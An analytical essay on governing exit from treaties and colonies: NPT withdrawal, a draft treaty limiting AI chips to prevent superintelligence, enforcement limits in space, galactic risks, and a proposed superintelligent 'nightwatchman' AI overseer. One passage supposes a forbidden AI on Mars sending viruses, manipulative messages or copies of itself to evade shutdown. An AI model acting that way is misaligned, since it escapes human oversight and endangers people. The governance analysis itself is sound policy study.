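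Iranian politicians have prepared to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Members of parliament submitted a withdrawal bill in September, according to Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). The secretary of Iran's security council ties the decision to any new attack in Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026). Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) reports that the head of parliament's national security committee promised that parliament would pass a law quickly once the leadership decides. Like the technology firms that threaten to emigrate, Iran can gain from the possibility of leaving even if it stays.

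If Iran did give notice, it would have a better argument than North Korea had in 1993, since the bombing of nuclear sites is plainly an extraordinary event related to the treaty's subject. Attacking a country to enforce an agreement can thus give it grounds to withdraw, and can also deprive the attackers of information. The strikes damaged plants that inspectors had been visiting, and the IAEA now cannot verify what has happened to the nuclear material.

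### A draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed attempt to write a stricter exit clause comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a complete draft treaty with fifteen articles. The United States and China would lead a coalition and at first be the only members of its Executive Council.

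The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would ban training any AI system with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly fewer than developers used for some leading models in 2025. Anyone who owned more than 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in declared buildings where inspectors could monitor them. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

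Scher and colleagues copy Article X's test for withdrawal almost word for word, but they then require a country to give a year's notice and, during that year, to help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. It must hand over or permanently disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond what they could readily find in earlier treaties.

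Countries that never join would fare no better. Only members could own dangerous quantities of AI chips, and they would normally refuse to sell any to outsiders, though outsiders could still rent computing power from monitored data centres in member countries. The Executive Council would have to unanimously approve any sale of chip-making equipment, even between members, partly because the buyer might later withdraw. The Council could also limit yearly world production of AI chips so that no country could stockpile them before leaving.

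If a member suspected another of cheating, the accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Council could then order closer monitoring, demand that the offender give up hardware, or call for sanctions. When there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence, any member could take "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres. Force is meant to be a last resort, and the draft prohibits conquest and regime change. These powers also cover countries that have left or never joined.

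| | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounds for leaving** | Extraordinary events threaten the country's supreme interests, in its own judgement | The same |
| **Notice** | Three months, to all members and the Security Council, with reasons | Twelve months, to the coalition's technical body, with no reasons required |
| **Equipment** | The country keeps it, unless a supply contract provides otherwise | The country gives up or disables large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment |
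| **Inspection** | The treaty's inspections end with membership | Inspectors certify before departure that the country cannot build dangerous AI |
| **Countries that never join** | Members may supply nuclear material to those without nuclear weapons only under inspection | Members normally refuse to sell them AI chips |
| **Enforcement** | The treaty contains no penalties, but the IAEA can report violations to the Security Council | Any member may act against a violator, by force as a last resort |
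| **Amendments** | They bind only the members that ratify them | They take effect once the Executive Council agrees |

The draft makes staying out worse as well as leaving. In the earlier example, a government refused to join a treaty it could never leave because joining was worth −12 and staying out was worth zero. If staying out meant losing access to AI chips and was worth −15, the same government would join. Such a penalty might bring in most countries, but some would be joining under duress and could cite that as a grievance if they later wanted to withdraw.

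Smaller members would also have little say over later changes to the rules. Under the draft, the United States and China could adopt an amendment without them, whereas NPT members can refuse to ratify one. Smaller members could recommend changes and attend a conference every three years. If that failed, they could protest only by leaving, and they would lose their chips if they did.

The two leading powers, China and the United States, would be much harder to restrain. Everyone on the Executive Council must agree to a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, so either country could veto an inspection of itself. If one gave notice of withdrawal and then kept its data centres, the other could respond only with measures that risked a war between nuclear powers. The slowdown deal in *AI 2040* depends on the same two countries.

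A government that had decided to build superintelligence would not want to dismantle its own equipment during its final year in the agreement. Scher and colleagues discuss ways to rely less on its cooperation. Chips could contain switches that let a foreign government turn them off, or could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Members could also place their data centres in third countries, which could seize them if the owner withdrew. The draft agreement includes none of these measures, although they would address its greatest weakness.

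A country could also comply with the chip limit while it was a member, then combine its chips after leaving. By the paper's estimate, 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If a country owned 1,000 separate sets of 15 chips, inspectors would have no large cluster to remove. Once connected, the 15,000 chips could do the same work in about 19 hours, assuming equal efficiency. The requirement that a departing country be unable to build dangerous AI should cover these chips, but inspectors would first have to find them.

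Inspectors cannot remove what a country's researchers have learned, and copies of AI models are easy to hide. Scher and colleagues judged that the models available when they wrote did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running. By late 2026, however, AI was doing a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so a country that left the agreement with copies of recent models would have a useful workforce if it could find the chips to run them.

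The legal basis for acting against outsiders is also shaky. Members can promise not to retaliate against one another's Protective Actions, but a treaty cannot take away the rights of a country that never signed it. The draft relies on the UN Charter's right of self-defence, which applies "if an armed attack occurs", and many lawyers would deny that training an AI system is such an attack. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions on North Korea as a precedent for punishing a country after it has left. Those sanctions rested on the UN Charter, which North Korea had also signed and which has no withdrawal clause. North Korea therefore remained subject to the Security Council after it left the NPT and its inspections.

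### Communities that are not states

Neither document would give the fifty thousand applicants a right to leave, since only states can join or withdraw. The insurance argument also applies to them only weakly. They already live under the common order, so it does not need to offer them an exit to persuade them to join. It might need to offer one to an already independent colony that was considering whether to admit inspectors.

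North Korea's use of its membership is more directly relevant. An order that supplied an opt-out community with automated factories in exchange for inspections would repeat the NPT's bargain. The community could accept the machinery, learn to run and copy it, and then expel the inspectors. The authorities would need to decide in advance which machines it could keep if it did so and who would remove the rest. They would also need to agree on a response before anyone left, since governments had almost four years to stop North Korea and failed.

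Colonists could make the same complaint about inspectors that Iran did. Even peaceful colonists might refuse to let inspectors count their computers if they believed the count would be used as a target list. An order that used its inspectors' findings to plan attacks could therefore lose access to many communities that had done nothing wrong.

A colony would have less legal protection than a country. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another, but a community that no government recognised could not rely on that rule. This might make it easier for the common order to stop a dangerous laboratory there, but also to crush a harmless settlement that had displeased it. A written promise to use force only against specific forbidden acts, like the limits in the draft by Scher and colleagues, would matter more to the colonists than to a government with its own army.

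The largest practical difference between a country and a breakaway colony is that the country stays where it was when it withdraws. After the inspectors left Yongbyon, satellites could still photograph the reactor because its location was known. A breakaway colony would take its machinery with it, perhaps to a place out of view of any satellite.

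## How distance weakens enforcement in space

Authorities on Earth could learn of a violation in a space colony long before anyone could arrive to stop it. Radio messages travel at the speed of light and take hours at most within the solar system, but inspectors, police and spare parts have to go by rocket. If the colony were in another star system, a radio message would take years to reach Earth.

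| Destination | One-way signal | Journey | Soonest that people from Earth could respond in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit | Less than a hundredth of a second | Hours | Hours or days, with a rocket ready |
| The Moon | 1.3 seconds | About three days | Days |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | More than half a year | Seven months to almost three years |
| The nearest star | 4.2 years | 17 years | 21 years |
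| The Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million years | 10 million years | 12.5 million years |

The last two rows assume ships that travel at a quarter of the speed of light, hundreds of times faster than any spacecraft so far. If a colony is d light years away and ships travel at a fraction s of light speed, news of a violation takes d years to reach Earth and a ship takes another d/s years to get there. The response arrives after

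d(1 + 1/s) years

which can never be less than 2d, however good the engines.

### Data centres in orbit

On 25 November 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licensed SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, a constellation the company calls Starmind. In *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*, Szondy (2026) reports that the satellites are 70 to 75 metres in size and describes the plan as a way around the physical and regulatory limits on ground-based data centres.

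A fleet of that size is a long way off. Canales (2026), in *Starmind*, expects a demonstration and perhaps a pilot fleet. SpaceX has until November 2033 to launch the first satellite. Its goal of 100 gigawatts of orbital computing a year would take thousands of launches a year, but regulators have so far approved or cleared about 145 Starship launches a year. Four independent cost models estimate that computing in orbit would cost from 1.5 to more than 3 times as much as the same capacity on the ground. Canales used to work for Viasat, which opposed the licence, but the deadline and the launch requirement come from the licence and SpaceX's own filing.

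Hardware makers are preparing for AI computing in space. On 1 December Nvidia unveiled a version of its Vera Rubin AI platform that it had redesigned for space with SpaceX, according to *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX* (Jewett, 2026). Small experiments had begun by 2025, when the American start-up Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a single H100 chip and China launched a dozen computing satellites.

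Hardly anyone seems to have written about how to inspect such satellites. The main space treaty gives countries a right to visit one another's installations on the Moon and other celestial bodies, but not in orbit. An order would have its best chance to inspect them before launch. Chips reach orbit only on rockets, which leave from a few known sites, so inspectors could count the chips on the ground, much as they would count chips in declared buildings under the draft by Scher and colleagues.

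Telescopes could then check that count from the area of the solar panels. Sunlight near Earth carries about 1.36 kilowatts per square metre, and good solar panels turn roughly 30% of that into electricity, or 400 watts. An H100 and its share of the server need about 1.4 kilowatts, so each chip takes 3.5 square metres of panel, and the draft's limit of 16 chips would correspond to about 56 square metres. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so inspectors would also have to know which kind was on board.

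The order would need monitoring devices inside the satellites to tell whether one was answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model, and whether a thousand small ones were working together over laser links. The size of the panels would not show either. If an owner disabled the devices, the order could shut the ground stations, jam the radio links or send another spacecraft. Blowing a satellite up would be a last resort, because the fragments could hit other satellites for years.

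Orbit is therefore a poor place to escape a determined authority. Some checks might be easier there than in a city, where roofs hide what happens inside buildings.

### The fifty thousand go to Mars

An inspector could reach the Moon about three days after launch. Spacecraft in lunar orbit already photograph details about a metre across, including on the far side, which is not visible from Earth. A colony might hide a laboratory in a cave, but it would still have to release waste heat, which might reveal it.

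Mars is much harder to police. It comes closest to Earth only about every 26 months, and Haqq-Misra (2023), in *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*, expects supply ships to keep to that schedule. At 100 people per ship, the fifty thousand would need 500 ships. That many ships could hardly leave unnoticed, and the authorities could search each one before it left.

Afterwards the authorities would have less power. If the colonists expelled their inspectors just after a launch window to Mars closed, replacements might wait 26 months for the next one and then travel for seven more. Other governments had longer than that to stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, but the hypothetical team in Bostrom's example needed only a year to make its pathogen. More powerful rockets could shorten the wait by flying when the planets are badly placed.

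The order could instead keep inspectors and a small force on Mars permanently. They could reach most buildings within hours or days and still consult Earth the same afternoon. But unless they had their own base, they would depend on the colonists for air, and after twenty years they might feel more loyalty to their neighbours than to a government they knew from video messages.

An embargo would also be more dangerous in space than at sea. A Martian town has to manufacture its air, so it would probably need imported parts for longer than a floating city would. Withholding them might kill the farmers along with the people running the laboratory. Because nobody would want to do that, the threat of an embargo may not deter the people running the laboratory.

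But distance would also protect Earth from some dangers. A pathogen cannot cross space by itself, and a half-year voyage leaves time to notice that a ship's crew is ill. The twenty applicants who want an uninspected laboratory might be less dangerous on Mars than in a floating city a few days from the nearest port.

This protection fails if the danger can travel as information. The twenty could finish designing their pathogen on Mars and send the instructions to an accomplice on Earth in minutes. A forbidden AI could send computer viruses, persuasive messages or a copy of itself just as quickly, while anyone trying to shut it down in person would still need months to reach it.

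### What the Outer Space Treaty requires

The fifty thousand would legally remain under their governments' authority after moving to Mars. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has 110 parties, including every spacefaring country. Article II forbids countries from claiming territory in space, but Haqq-Misra explains that other articles still extend national authority there.

Article VI makes each country responsible for its national activities in space, including those of private companies, which require its "authorization and continuing supervision." Under Article VIII, the country that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it and its personnel. Landing the object on another planet does not change who owns it. An American habitat on Mars would therefore remain under American law, even though the United States could not claim the ground beneath it.

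The terms of service for Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, drew attention in 2020 for a clause in which customers recognise Mars as a "free planet" where no government on Earth has authority. The parties would settle disputes there under principles of self-government established by the settlers. A company and its customers cannot cancel a treaty between governments, so the clause does not release the United States from its duties. It might matter more in practice if SpaceX also owned the colony's only ships and radio links, because American officials would then need the company's help to supervise anyone there.

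Even a willing government might find the duty hard to carry out. Haqq-Misra doubts that continuous monitoring of a Martian settlement would be practical, especially if private companies had technology that most state agencies lacked. Article XII lets countries visit one another's installations on other planets, on a reciprocal basis and after reasonable notice. No country has tested this right, and the notice would give a colony time to move whatever it wanted to hide.

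The Outer Space Treaty also has gaps that a colony could use. Article VIII clearly covers a habitat that arrived by rocket, but less clearly covers a town that robots built from Martian rock for people born on Mars. A company might launch from a country that never ratified the treaty, although Haqq-Misra expects this to have political consequences. Any member can withdraw on a year's notice without giving a reason, which makes the treaty easier to leave than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires one.

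These gaps may last. Haqq-Misra predicts that the major spacefaring countries will resist both new treaties and any new authority above them. He bases this on cases such as the 1979 Moon Agreement, which no country able to launch spacecraft has ratified, but says the pattern might not hold. An order powerful enough to audit every data centre on Earth might well be able to change space law too.

### War and despotism in the solar system

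In *Dark Skies* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Deudney opposes human colonies on other planets, mining on moons and asteroids, and large structures in space, because he expects them to lead to war and tyranny. He welcomes space science, defences against asteroids, and satellites that monitor treaties. *Brightening the Skies* (Crawford, 2022) summarises and answers his book.

Colonies might fight one another, or Earth, over resources. They might also learn to move asteroids, which would let them steer one towards Earth as well as away from it. An asteroid could take years to arrive, though, so anyone who had tracked it would have time to push it away. Deudney also raises the more distant possibility that colonists evolve into beings with little in common with humans, who might even cause our extinction.

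Deudney argues that independent space colonies could lead to tyranny both on Earth and in the colonies themselves. A world government with no outside enemies has little need to concentrate armed power, but independent colonies would give it neighbours to fear, and that fear could turn a government with checks and balances into a despotic one. Following the astrobiologist Charles Cockell, Deudney also expects the environment in the colonies to favour despots, because it is hard to defy whoever controls the oxygen. A woman like Meliha could not walk out of a Martian town even if it had no guards.

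Robert Zubrin, an advocate of settling Mars, replies that people will not move to tyrannical colonies, so colonies will have to offer freedom. The need to attract settlers could restrain the rulers of a young colony that is short of workers. It would give much less protection to people born there, or to immigrants who discovered after arriving that the colony's advertising was false and that they could not afford the return fare.

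Crawford agrees with Deudney that independent colonies would be dangerous, and calls the libertarian hope of escaping all government in space naive. But he points out that rival states already threaten one another with extinction on Earth. If people can build a world government that stops this, which he thinks they must do anyway, they can extend it to the planets. He proposes a federation that each colony joins when it is founded, with a central government that handles only what members cannot handle alone. The political dissenters among the fifty thousand could then have their own constitution on Mars, but their exit would be only internal because they would still belong to the federation.

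Crawford argues that the solar system is not too large for a federation if distance is measured by how long a message takes. In 1787 a letter from New Hampshire to Georgia might have taken weeks, while a message to Pluto takes about five hours. The comparison works well for lawmaking and courts, since Martian representatives could vote in a federal assembly and a judge on Earth could decide a Martian case in an afternoon of recorded statements. It is much weaker for enforcement. In 1787 soldiers, like letters, could travel from one state to another in weeks, but a judge's order would reach Mars in minutes while the marshals would take half a year or more to get there.

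American history also supports Crawford less than he suggests. He notes that none of the 37 states that joined the original 13 became totalitarian. Yet by 1860 slaveholders in the southern states held nearly four million people in bondage, under a constitution that guaranteed each state a republican government. He acknowledges that slavery led to a catastrophic civil war but argues that without a federation the states would have fought many more. That may be true, but the war ended slavery because federal armies could march to Georgia. A federation that included Mars would need some of its forces to live there, which again raises the problem of their loyalty.

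Émile Torres takes Deudney's argument further in a 2018 essay for Nautilus. As people spread to other worlds, evolution and deliberate enhancement would split them into different species, with different languages, emotions and religions. These species might struggle to understand one another's intentions, or doubt whether the others were conscious. Each would then arm itself in case the others attacked, and see its neighbours' defences as preparation for an attack. International relations scholars call this spiral the security dilemma, and it can lead to war between societies that all want peace.

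On Earth, people escape the dilemma by submitting to a government that punishes violence. Torres argues that no government could do this across interstellar distances, because its police would arrive far too late. Deterrence would also fail, because with billions of civilisations a victim might never learn who had attacked, and a first strike might leave nobody to retaliate.

Both objections are much weaker within the solar system. Mars is minutes away by radio, there would be few suspects, and Martians would take a very long time to evolve naturally into another species, though enhancement could be faster. A federation might keep the peace among a few planets even if Torres is right about the galaxy.

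### The fifty thousand go to another star

A starship could not leave in secret, because its launch would take too much energy to hide. At a quarter of the speed of light, each kilogram has about 3 × 10¹⁵ joules of kinetic energy. If the ship weighed ten tonnes for each of its 50,000 passengers, getting it up to speed would take about 1.5 × 10²⁴ joules. That is more than 2,000 years of the world's present energy use, not counting waste or braking at the other end.

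Digital minds could travel using much less energy. Sending a one-tonne probe that carried them, along with machines to build whatever they needed on arrival, would take less energy than the world uses in two days. After an industrial explosion, many groups might be able to send one.

Anyone who can send such a probe can also aim it at a planet. A one-tonne probe at that speed would strike with the energy of about 700 megatons of TNT, roughly 14 times the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. If it were launched from the nearest star, people on Earth could detect the launch almost 13 years before the impact. At 99% of light speed, they could have about 16 days' warning.

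Once the fifty thousand had settled, nobody on Earth could supervise them in any ordinary sense. The Outer Space Treaty would still apply, but a reciprocal inspection visit would take a large part of the inspector's life. The order could send a governor and a garrison with them, but a reader commenting on Robin Hanson's Overcoming Bias essay *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* asks why they would keep obeying a distant authority when relief would take generations to arrive.

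Hanson, an economist, expects a strong world government to ban interstellar colonies or tightly control them. He thinks such a government is likely within a few centuries, because people keep asking larger institutions to solve their problems. It might limit population growth, restrain economic competition and stop people's values from drifting away from their ancestors'. An independent colony could undo this by growing without limit and outcompeting the worlds that held back. Its success would also lower the status of officials at home.

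Control would then have to be nearly perfect. Hanson argues that a single lasting failure can cancel every success, because the descendants of one group that escapes can keep expanding. If each of the group's colonies founded another every thousand years, one colony would become about a thousand in ten thousand years. The risk of escape rises as colonies multiply, move further apart and acquire better technology, so a government that wanted to keep control would be tempted to prevent even the first colony.

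Hanson predicts this conflict but doesn't recommend a ban, and his prediction is part of a speculative discussion of aliens and UFOs. It depends on a world government that cares about growth and values as well as catastrophe. A government that wanted only to prevent mass killing could ignore a colony that merely had more children or stranger customs. Another commenter doubts that any ban could last, since people still escape from North Korea. A starship needs far more energy than a person crossing a river, so a ban would be easier to enforce at first, but enforcement would become harder as probes got smaller and energy got cheaper.

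An early mistake might still be reversible. Jordan Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, observes that later ships could overtake earlier ones. At 1% of light speed, the fifty thousand would need over 400 years to reach the nearest star. A ship that left three centuries after them at a quarter of light speed would get there first. The order could then have inspectors waiting when they arrived, though they might reasonably feel that this broke the promise made to them.

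### Dangers that could spread across a galaxy

Spreading out protects people from any disaster that stays in one place. Stone accepts that colonies elsewhere would survive an asteroid impact or a nuclear war on Earth. He worries about disasters that could destroy a spacefaring civilisation of any size. For each one, he gives his own guess at the percentage chance that it is possible and the percentage chance that it would end a galaxy-wide civilisation if it happened.

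| Danger | Guess that it is possible | Guess that it would end a galactic civilisation |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Self-replicating machines that hunt for life | 100% | 75% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |
| Vacuum decay, a bubble of destruction expanding at light speed | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter, which might convert ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% |
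| Collapse of society, or loss of what makes it valuable | 10% | 100% |
| A collision or other contact with another universe | 10% | 100% |
| Altered laws or constants of physics | 10% | 100% |
| Decay of the particles that make up matter | 10% | 100% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% |

Stone gives no danger 100% in both columns, but he considers it extremely likely that at least one is both real and powerful enough. Multiplying his two guesses for each row and treating the rows as independent gives a 99.6% chance of this.

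Stone argues that even a tiny yearly chance of one star system setting off such a disaster grows towards certainty across millions of systems and billions of years. The risk accumulates in the same way as it did for a thousand colonies on Earth. He suspects that the most likely motive would be compassion, since somebody might destroy the galaxy to end terrible suffering that nothing else could stop. He would ban interstellar travel until people had worked out how to govern it.

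The philosopher Toby Ord, replying to Stone, supplies a simple model of how the benefits and dangers of spreading out compare. Suppose that each planet has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying everyone. As long as any planet survives, its people can resettle the others. With n planets, the chance per century of losing everything is roughly

0.1ⁿ + n/1,000,000

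as long as n is far below a million. One planet faces a risk of about 10% and two face about 1%. The risk is lowest at six planets, at about seven in a million, and then starts to rise because each new planet adds more danger than safety. With a million planets it reaches about 63% a century. Ord chose the numbers arbitrarily, but the model explains how a few colonies could make humanity safer and a great many could make it less safe.

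Ord also suggests, in the same reply to Stone, that the number of independent governments may matter more than the number of people. Doubling the population of a well-governed star system need not double the danger, because its government can restrain even the most reckless citizen, but nobody can restrain the most reckless system in a galaxy without a common government. This favours Crawford's approach over independence, if anyone could make his approach work at such distances.

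### Whether the dangers are real

Stone's conclusion depends heavily on technology favouring attackers. He argues that countries take centuries to build but nuclear weapons could destroy one within an hour. He also cannot imagine a defence against machines that study their target and redesign themselves. He admits that most people he has talked to disagree.

Lukas Finnveden, one of Stone's critics, thinks space is more likely to be defence-dominant, meaning that holding territory there would be much easier than conquering it. To destroy something very far away, an attacker has to concentrate a lot of energy on a small spot, and a defender can move the target unpredictably while the beam or projectile is on its way. An advanced civilisation could also watch for hostile machines and destroy them before they multiplied. Space stations could dodge attacks, but Earth might be among the last places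 to benefit from this defence because anyone can calculate a planet's position centuries ahead.

A strong defence would also protect colonies that abuse their captives. In another reply to Stone, Aviel Parrack imagines discovering that a distant colony practises endless torture and sending ships to stop it, but the ships cannot get in. Although defence dominance would make a breakaway colony less dangerous to outsiders, it would put the colony's captives in much more danger, including digital minds, whom an inspector would find hardest to protect.

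Other critics dispute the physics, because several of the dangers on the list require current theories to be wrong, or right in ways that nobody has confirmed. Finnveden points out to Stone that something can be consistent with the laws of physics and still be impossible to bring about. Physicists can describe a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms, so nobody could build one. Vacuum decay might likewise be possible even if no technology could start it. Cosmic rays already collide at far higher energies than any accelerator has reached, apparently without triggering vacuum decay, though this is weaker evidence about what a deliberate attempt with future equipment could do.

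Some entries have little to do with colonies. A collision with another universe, for example, would happen whether or not the fifty thousand leave. Finnveden also doubts that societal collapse would spread from one system to every other the way vacuum decay would.

These objections greatly reduce the total. Suppose defence protects everyone from hostile machines, superintelligence and aliens, and collapse does not spread. Stone says a conservative estimate for the speculative physics would be nearer 1% than 10%, so strange matter, particle decay, time travel, altered physics and other universes each get 1% here. If vacuum decay gets 10%, an invented figure, the chance that at least one danger is real and powerful enough falls from 99.6% to about 14%. If one of them did turn out to be real and powerful enough, having millions of independent colonies would still be a terrible idea.

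Perhaps colonies would not want to use such weapons. Civilisations would need little policing if they tended to become good as they matured, but Parrack thinks this tendency is unlikely, and Torres expects them to diverge. Even if they all became kind, that might not be enough, since Stone thinks compassion is the most likely reason for someone to end everything. Colonies that agreed suffering is bad would also have to agree on what to do about suffering they could not reach.

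In *Space Settlement and the Time of Perils*, Rendall (2024) argues that a few worlds could survive a hostile superintelligence by cutting off communication, so that it could not trick them, or by giving up modern technology. With enough settlements, even a small surviving minority could have a long future. But a world that accepts no messages would also be closed to inspectors, and its isolation would not protect it from vacuum decay.

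The most complete protection would be to get so far away that nothing could ever catch up. Jelle Donders suggested to Stone that probes leaving in opposite directions at nearly the speed of light would separate at nearly twice that speed, beyond the reach of any common disaster. Another commenter, Dan Keys, corrected this. Speeds close to that of light do not simply add up. If two probes leave Earth in opposite directions at speeds u and v, each sees the other receding at

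(u + v) / (1 + uv/c²)

where c is the speed of light. Two probes that each travel at 0.7c therefore separate at about 0.94c, and a disaster that spreads at light speed would eventually reach both.

The expansion of the universe can permanently separate colonies in distant galaxies, because the space between them grows faster than light can cross it. But this takes billions of years, and it does not happen inside a galaxy. Gravity also holds the Milky Way and Andromeda together, so even colonists who travelled 2.5 million light years to Andromeda could still be affected by events here.

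The fifty thousand, only four light years away, could therefore threaten Earth, and Earth could threaten them, for as long as both existed. In his reply to Stone, Finnveden is nevertheless fairly optimistic. He expects interstellar travel to be slow and difficult enough that people will have very capable AI, and plenty of time to consult it, before the first colonists leave. One solution he mentions is to send AI monitors with the colonists to enforce the law without waiting for Earth.

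## Rules and overseers that travel with those who leave

Sending AI monitors with the colonists, as Finnveden suggests, is the most ambitious way to let people leave while still overseeing them. Simpler methods might be enough for colonies closer to home. A governing order could offer a colony self-government in return for inspection, limit what it may own, delay its departure, or rely on its neighbours to police it. The order could also settle space with machines and send no independent colonists.

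In 2026 Stone followed his list of galactic dangers with a survey of remedies. He reasons that if space contains actors that are powerful, divergent and abundant, one of them will eventually set off a catastrophe. Powerful actors have the means to start one, divergent actors make their own decisions and may come to hold very different values, and with abundant actors even a very unlikely act will happen somewhere. Removing any one of these features would reduce the danger.

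Stone is unsure of these views. He puts the chance that galactic dangers are real and strong enough at between 20% and 70%, depending on the day. He declines to pick a favourite remedy because he doesn't want to help lock one in. His analysis was meant for whole star systems, but it also applies to smaller colonies.

| Remedy | What it mainly reduces | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-government in return for inspection | Power to do forbidden things unseen | Colonists may expel the inspectors |
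| Limits on resources | Power | Several colonies can pool what they have |
| Delayed departure | Number of independent colonies, for a time | Everyone who could leave has to wait |
| Policing by neighbours | Power | Each neighbour may leave the work to others |
| An overseer on board | Power, and divergence on a few rules | The overseer may be flawed |
| Expansion without independent colonists | Number of independent colonies | People who wanted their own colony don't get one |

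### Inspection, limits and delay

Under the simplest bargain, a colony gets its own constitution, courts and schools in exchange for giving the order the right to inspect a short list of things, such as computers and biological equipment. The order could discourage the colonists from expelling its inspectors, as North Korea did, by delivering advanced machinery in instalments, one after each successful inspection. This would stop working once the colonists could build the machines themselves, which is a reason to limit their industry too.

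Stone would cap resources at the smallest amount that would let their owner start a galactic catastrophe. Only the enforcer could lawfully own more, so it could overpower anyone who broke the rule. For the fifty thousand, the order might cap electricity or AI chips. But a chip cap would not stop a pathogen laboratory, which needs few chips, and Stone accepts that resource limits would not prevent dangers that take little energy to start.

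Colonies could also each obey the limit and then combine their resources. A forbidden project would take two colonies if the cap were half of what it needed, and ten if the cap were a tenth. Suppose each colony has an independent 20% chance of reporting the plan. The chance of keeping it secret would be 0.8², or 64%, with two colonies and 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, with ten. A low cap therefore helps even if it cannot prevent pooling, though it also keeps harmless colonies poor. Stone suggests the enforcer might oversee communications between colonies, but worries about how this would affect their freedom.

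Any cap would have to take effect early. *How to make the future better* lists the ability to grab unowned resources in the solar system as one reason space governance could be important. A Martian town that claimed the first few rich asteroids could use their metal to reach many more, and might soon become too strong for anyone to limit.

Delay would give people time to work out such rules and notice their own mistakes. *The most important thing we'll ever do* points out that almost every society has committed serious moral errors, and warns that settlers could spread ours through space. But 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* cautions that a long delay may require more agreement than countries and companies can reach. It recommends deciding in advance how to allocate property and restrict weapons. Setting these rules early seems the better plan for Mars, since people may want to go there long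 before philosophers settle the moral questions.

A commenter on Forethought's nightwatchman essay suggests a gradual version, in which the authorities would increase everyone's resources tenfold, see what went wrong, and then decide whether to do it again. They could discover many failures this way while the people causing them were still within reach.

Neighbours might do some of the policing. Stone considers an arrangement in which colonies unite against any that exceeds its limit, since an overgrown colony could dominate the rest. However, a few colonies might reject the limit and merge, and among billions this would probably happen often. Forethought adds that neighbours would rather strengthen their own defences and let others spend the resources to punish an aggressor. Policing by neighbours is more promising at sea, where the order's own ships would be among them.

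Stone's last group of remedies keeps independent colonists out of space. Machines could gather energy from other stars while people stayed at home, or people could live in digital worlds from which they could not affect anything outside. The political dissenters could have any constitution they liked in a digital world, but they would depend completely on whoever ran the computers, and somebody would still have to check for captive minds. The farmers would be unlikely to accept a digital world, because they want to get away from talking machines.

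### A nightwatchman on every probe

In 2025 Stone listed what a government would need to prevent galactic catastrophes. It would have to travel with or ahead of the colonists, know every route to disaster, and be able to detect and stop anyone who took one. It would also have to be impossible to overthrow or avoid. He remarked that several of these requirements "basically describe God", and that the whole system had "very authoritarian vibes".

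In August 2026, Forethought proposed a much more limited ruler to provide this protection, developing an idea that *AI 2040* mentions in passing. Every probe that left the solar system would carry a nightwatchman, a superintelligent AI that enforces a short universal code on everyone in the new colony. The name comes from Nozick's "night-watchman state", which protects people and their property and does little else. Forethought argues that enforcement has to be local because anyone in another galaxy might take millions of years to learn of a crime and respond.

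The universal code forbids colonists to seize resources that belong to others, destroy the universe or create astronomical suffering. It could also stop them from wasting whole stars' worth of energy on a race to claim territory. Colonists would otherwise govern themselves. Contracts with other star systems would be almost worthless if a victim of fraud in Andromeda had to wait millions of years to find out, so colonists could ask the nightwatchman to enforce them. The nightwatchman might also collect taxes for shared projects, such as defence against aliens, though Forethought is less sure about this.

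To enforce the code, the nightwatchman would keep what Forethought calls a "decisive strategic advantage", enough power to prevail over anyone in the colony. It would monitor industrial growth and the creation of any new superintelligence. Colonists could build a superintelligence only if it was loyal to the nightwatchman or unable to interfere with it.

The colonists' technology might still catch up with the overseer's. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a separate proposal for a peacekeeping AI on Earth, would have the overseer keep improving itself so that other AI systems could safely improve too. But any guarantee about the original overseer might not apply to the improved version.

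The nightwatchman would let no probe leave the colony without a copy of the nightwatchman, so every daughter colony would have one too. If one probe left without a copy, the colony it founded and all the colonies descended from it might never be watched. Forethought suggests the rule could exempt very slow probes and those that carry no self-replicating machines. It warns against sending capable probes first and overseers later, since the colonists might outrun or overpower the overseers.

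Computers can preserve instructions far more exactly than human institutions can. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes how an order could align an AI with a constitution, store copies of the AI in several places, and reload the original as a check. This would protect the constitution from gradual corruption whether it was good or bad.

The universal code could change if legitimate authorities sent updates, for instance after a vote. Suppose the furthest voters live *d* light years from Earth. The proposal takes *d* years to reach them, their ballots take *d* years to return, and the result takes another *d* years to reach them. A full vote therefore takes at least

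3*d* years

which is almost 13 years for the nearest star and 3,000 years for a colony 1,000 light years away. By comparison, Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together when messages took up to about three months. In that time light travels only about a seventeenth of the way to the nearest star.

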